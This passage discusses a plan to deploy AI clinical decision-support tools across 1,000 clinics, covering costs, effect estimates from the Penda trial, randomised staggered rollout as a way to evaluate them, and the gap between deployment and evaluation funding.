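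The $50 million budget comes to $50,000 per clinic. At Penda's cost of $0.04 per patient, a clinic with 10,000 visits a year would spend $400 a year running the model. Most of the money can therefore go to equipment, local adaptation and the kind of coaching that got Penda's officers to act on alerts.

The Penda trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Across 1,000 clinics with 10,000 visits a year each, that would mean 50,000 fewer failures a year, with a margin of uncertainty from 130,000 fewer to 10,000 more. On these numbers, waiting to deploy seems the worse choice. But clinics without Penda's laboratories, pharmacies and audits could do worse than the unfavorable end of that range.

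The plan could meet much of both demands. A thousand clinics cannot all start on the same day, so the organisers could draw lots for the order and compare clinics that have the tools with those still waiting. No patient would wait longer than the schedule already requires, and the organisers could stop the rollout if results were bad. People already have general-purpose assistants on their phones, so researchers studying those would have to vary something other than access, such as who gets help using one. The Kenyan trial of FarmerChat does this.

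Money for deployment is growing faster than money for evaluation. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. The fund for evaluating health AI is much smaller, at $60 million. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health* describes the fund's first call, which covers decision-support tools for community and primary health workers. This scope suits the 1,000-clinic plan well, but it leaves out farmers and patients who ask a general-purpose assistant on their own.
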